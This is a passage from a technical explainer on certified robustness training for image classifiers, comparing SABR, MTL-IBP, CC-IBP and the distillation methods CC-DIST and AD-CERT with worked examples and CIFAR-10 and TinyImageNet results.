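2. Choose a smaller limit τ, which is a fraction λ of ε.
3. If necessary, move the point towards the original image until a box of radius τ around it fits inside the allowed region.
4. Compute interval bounds for that small box and use them in the loss.

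For example, if a pixel has a value of 0.50, ε is 0.10 and λ is 0.2, then τ is 0.02. If PGD moves the pixel to 0.60, SABR moves the centre back to 0.58 and computes bounds for values from 0.56 to 0.60. IBP training would use the whole range from 0.40 to 0.60.

Shrinking the box reduces the errors more than proportionally. For example, a ReLU whose input is centred on −1 always outputs zero if the input can vary by 0.5 either way, but its output ranges from 0 to 0.5 if the input can vary by 1.5. Müller and colleagues proved that, when negative centres are more common than positive ones, the average width of the output grows faster than the width of the input. They found that trained networks do have more inactive ReLUs than active ones.

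The worst image may lie outside the small box, so SABR's loss is not a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR becomes IBP training when λ is 1 and approaches adversarial training as λ shrinks towards 0.

### Mixing the two losses

De Palma and colleagues showed that a simple weighted average works about as well. Their MTL-IBP loss is

(1 − α) · PGD loss + α · IBP loss.

In the two-class example, the PGD loss is 0.127 and the IBP loss is 4.018. With α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.99 × 0.127 + 0.01 × 4.018 = 0.166. The IBP term makes up about a quarter of this total despite its small weight, because the IBP loss is much larger than the PGD loss. With α = 0.5, the total is 2.07.

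CC-IBP, a similar method, averages the margins and then computes the loss. With α = 0.01, the averaged margin is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−4) = 1.94, and the loss is 0.134. With α = 0.5, the averaged margin is −1 and the loss is 1.31. CC-IBP's loss is never higher than MTL-IBP's for the same α, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins.

SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP all belong to a family that De Palma and colleagues call expressive losses. A loss with a setting α between 0 and 1 is expressive if

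- it equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the certified loss at α = 1,
- it always stays between those two, and
- it rises continuously as α increases.

They suggest that this adjustability matters more than the exact formula. When they tuned three simple losses of this kind, all three matched or beat the more complicated methods of the time.

### Why the loss doesn't have to be an upper bound

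In the example, the MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.01 is 0.166, which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.20. A low MTL-IBP loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust on an image. After training, a sound verifier checks the network, and its proofs are valid regardless of the loss or how the network was trained.

The loss only has to produce a network that this verifier can handle. With branch and bound, the verifier can certify many images for which simple bounds fail. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, CROWN certified 51.4% of the test images and branch and bound certified 63.2%. Training that network until simple bounds worked on every image that branch and bound certified would probably have reduced its clean accuracy further.

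At 8/255, the same comparison gives 34.6% and 35.4%, so splitting ReLUs hardly helps and training has to make the bounds themselves tight. The best weight for the IBP loss in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* is therefore higher at 8/255 (0.5) than at 2/255 (0.01). The paper also reports results for a range of weights on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the network became too hard to verify.

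De Palma and colleagues found that settings of α that brought the training loss closer to the true worst-case loss did not always give a better combination of clean and certified accuracy. One likely reason is that the worst-case loss measures only robustness. A network could have a low worst-case loss and still contain too many unstable ReLUs for a verifier to handle.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

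Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, so two methods from 2026 use them as teachers in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher. In both methods, the teacher and student share a seven-layer convolutional architecture, and the student's loss includes interval bounds that keep it verifiable.

De Palma (2026) introduced the first, CC-DIST, in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. CC-DIST trains the student to match the teacher's features, which are the inputs to its last layer. The loss is the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for the distance between the student's features and the teacher's.

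The penalty also mixes attacks and bounds. Suppose one of the teacher's features is 1.0 on the clean image. The same feature in the student is 1.2 on the attacked image and has interval bounds of 0 and 3. With α = 0.1, the mixed range runs from 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.08 to 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.38. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's 1.0 to the farther end, 1.38, which is about 0.14.

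On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255, CC-DIST averaged 81.6% clean accuracy and 64.4% certified accuracy over six runs, compared with 79.8% and 63.5% for CC-IBP alone. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point, and certified accuracy didn't change significantly.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduced the other method, AD-CERT, which has the loss

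(1 − α) · KL( teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image ) + α · IBP loss.

The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also part of the TRADES loss. It replaces MTL-IBP's PGD loss, so the student learns to output the teacher's probabilities on attacked images instead of complete confidence in the correct label. Even on images that the student already classifies correctly, cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct logit moves further ahead of the others. With the divergence, if the teacher gives "frog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" 0.1, the best margin between those two logits is ln(0.8/0.1), about 2.1, and a larger margin would raise the loss. This may help because the loss doesn't encourage the network to keep enlarging its logits, which could also widen its interval bounds.

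The next table compares the AD-CERT students with their teachers on CIFAR-10.

| Limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | none of 10 images |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | none of 10 images |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

Ten images are too few to estimate a teacher's certified accuracy, even though the verifier had 1,000 seconds for each. De Palma's tests give a better estimate. On the first 500 test images at 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2% for an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture and 64.4% for its student. At 8/255, the figures were 0.0% and 35.8%.

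Having a teacher may matter more than whether the teacher is robust. An AD-CERT student whose teacher had only standard training still reached 53.3% clean and 35.4% certified accuracy at 8/255, within half a percentage point of the main result. CC-DIST seems to depend more on how the teacher was trained, since De Palma found that teachers without adversarial training gave worse results.

The AD-CERT student for 2/255 took about seven hours to train and three days to certify on part of a GPU. For 8/255, training took about four hours and certification took ten. Networks trained with a small weight on the bounds need more branch and bound to certify.

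### How the methods compare

These are published results on CIFAR-10, collected in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Most come from CTBench, a benchmark for which Mao and colleagues retrained the earlier methods with the same software. For TAPS, the table uses either the original method or a version that starts from SABR's small box, whichever had the higher certified accuracy.

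| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

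At 2/255, combining attacks with bounds raised the certified accuracy of IBP training by about eight points and its clean accuracy by ten. Later methods added much less. At 8/255, the newest ReLU method has a certified accuracy only half a point higher than IBP's, although clean accuracy has improved.

SortNet does best at 8/255 because of its architecture. Its units compute distances instead of weighted sums, so if no pixel changes by more than ε, no logit does either. Any image with a margin above 2ε can therefore be proved safe without branch and bound. At 2/255, SortNet certifies eight points less than AD-CERT. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at 8/255.

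The comparison between CC-DIST and AD-CERT depends on who trained the networks. The 64.60% for CC-DIST is De Palma's own result, apparently from the first of the six runs. When AD-CERT's developers retrained CC-DIST with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy was 59.80%. They accept that more tuning might narrow this gap. AD-CERT leads the retrained CC-DIST by more than five points, but it leads De Palma's result by only half a point and has lower clean accuracy. De Palma's figure is the fairer comparison because developers usually tune their own method more carefully than a rival's.

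### Are the comparisons fair?

Kaulen and colleagues argue that uneven tuning is a problem throughout this field. Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but papers usually report results for a single network. As a result, one method may look better than another just because its developers chose a different balance.

To compare methods more fairly, they ran an automated search over the training settings of four of them, with 300 trials for each method on each benchmark. They then compared the networks that gave the best trade-offs, meaning that no other network from that method was at least as good on both measures and better on one. These are some of the results, with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

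| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 42.1% / 27.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

Older methods improved a lot with better settings. One important change was restoring the gradual shift from clean loss to certified loss, which Gowal and colleagues had used but later researchers had dropped. At a limit of 8/255, all four methods give similar results, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled. At the smaller limits, the newer methods are clearly better, with SABR tending to have higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP higher certified accuracy.

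These results weaken the case for distillation. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT has 40.1% clean and 28.2% certified accuracy. Retuned MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher, with almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT leads retuned MTL-IBP by about half a point, roughly the variation Kaulen and colleagues saw between repeated runs. However, nobody has retuned AD-CERT or CC-DIST in the same way, and they might improve too.

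The published scores are also probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using test-set results. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments to keep the results comparable. When they instead chose settings using a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, every method did worse on the test set at 2/255, although part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on. Tuning on the test set makes certified accuracy a less reliable estimate for new images, but it doesn't invalidate any individual proof.

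### The gap between certified and empirical accuracy

The best adversarially trained network classifies 74.97% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the best certified accuracy in the table above is 40.39%, or 35.84% for a ReLU network. The gap is wider on ImageNet, where CC-DIST certifies 14.1% of the downscaled images at 1/255, while the best adversarially trained network classifies 71.0% of full-size images correctly under AutoAttack at the larger limit of 4/255.

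For ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, most of this gap comes from comparing networks of very different sizes. AD-CERT's teacher has only seven layers and was trained without synthetic images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 41.99%, 33 points below the record but only six points above its student's certified accuracy. The student's certified accuracy is within one point of its own accuracy under AutoAttack, so a better verifier could hardly raise it at this limit. Any large improvement has to come from training more robust networks that remain verifiable.

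Larger networks and more data have greatly improved adversarial training, but it isn't clear how much they would help certified training. Kaulen and colleagues tried wider, narrower, deeper and shallower versions of the seven-layer network at 2/255. The wide version did very well, but the standard one still gave some of the best trade-offs. De Palma mentions earlier work in which generated images improved certified networks with special architectures such as SortNet, and hopes that larger teachers would also help ReLU networks. But in deeper networks, the bounds would have to stay tight through more layers.
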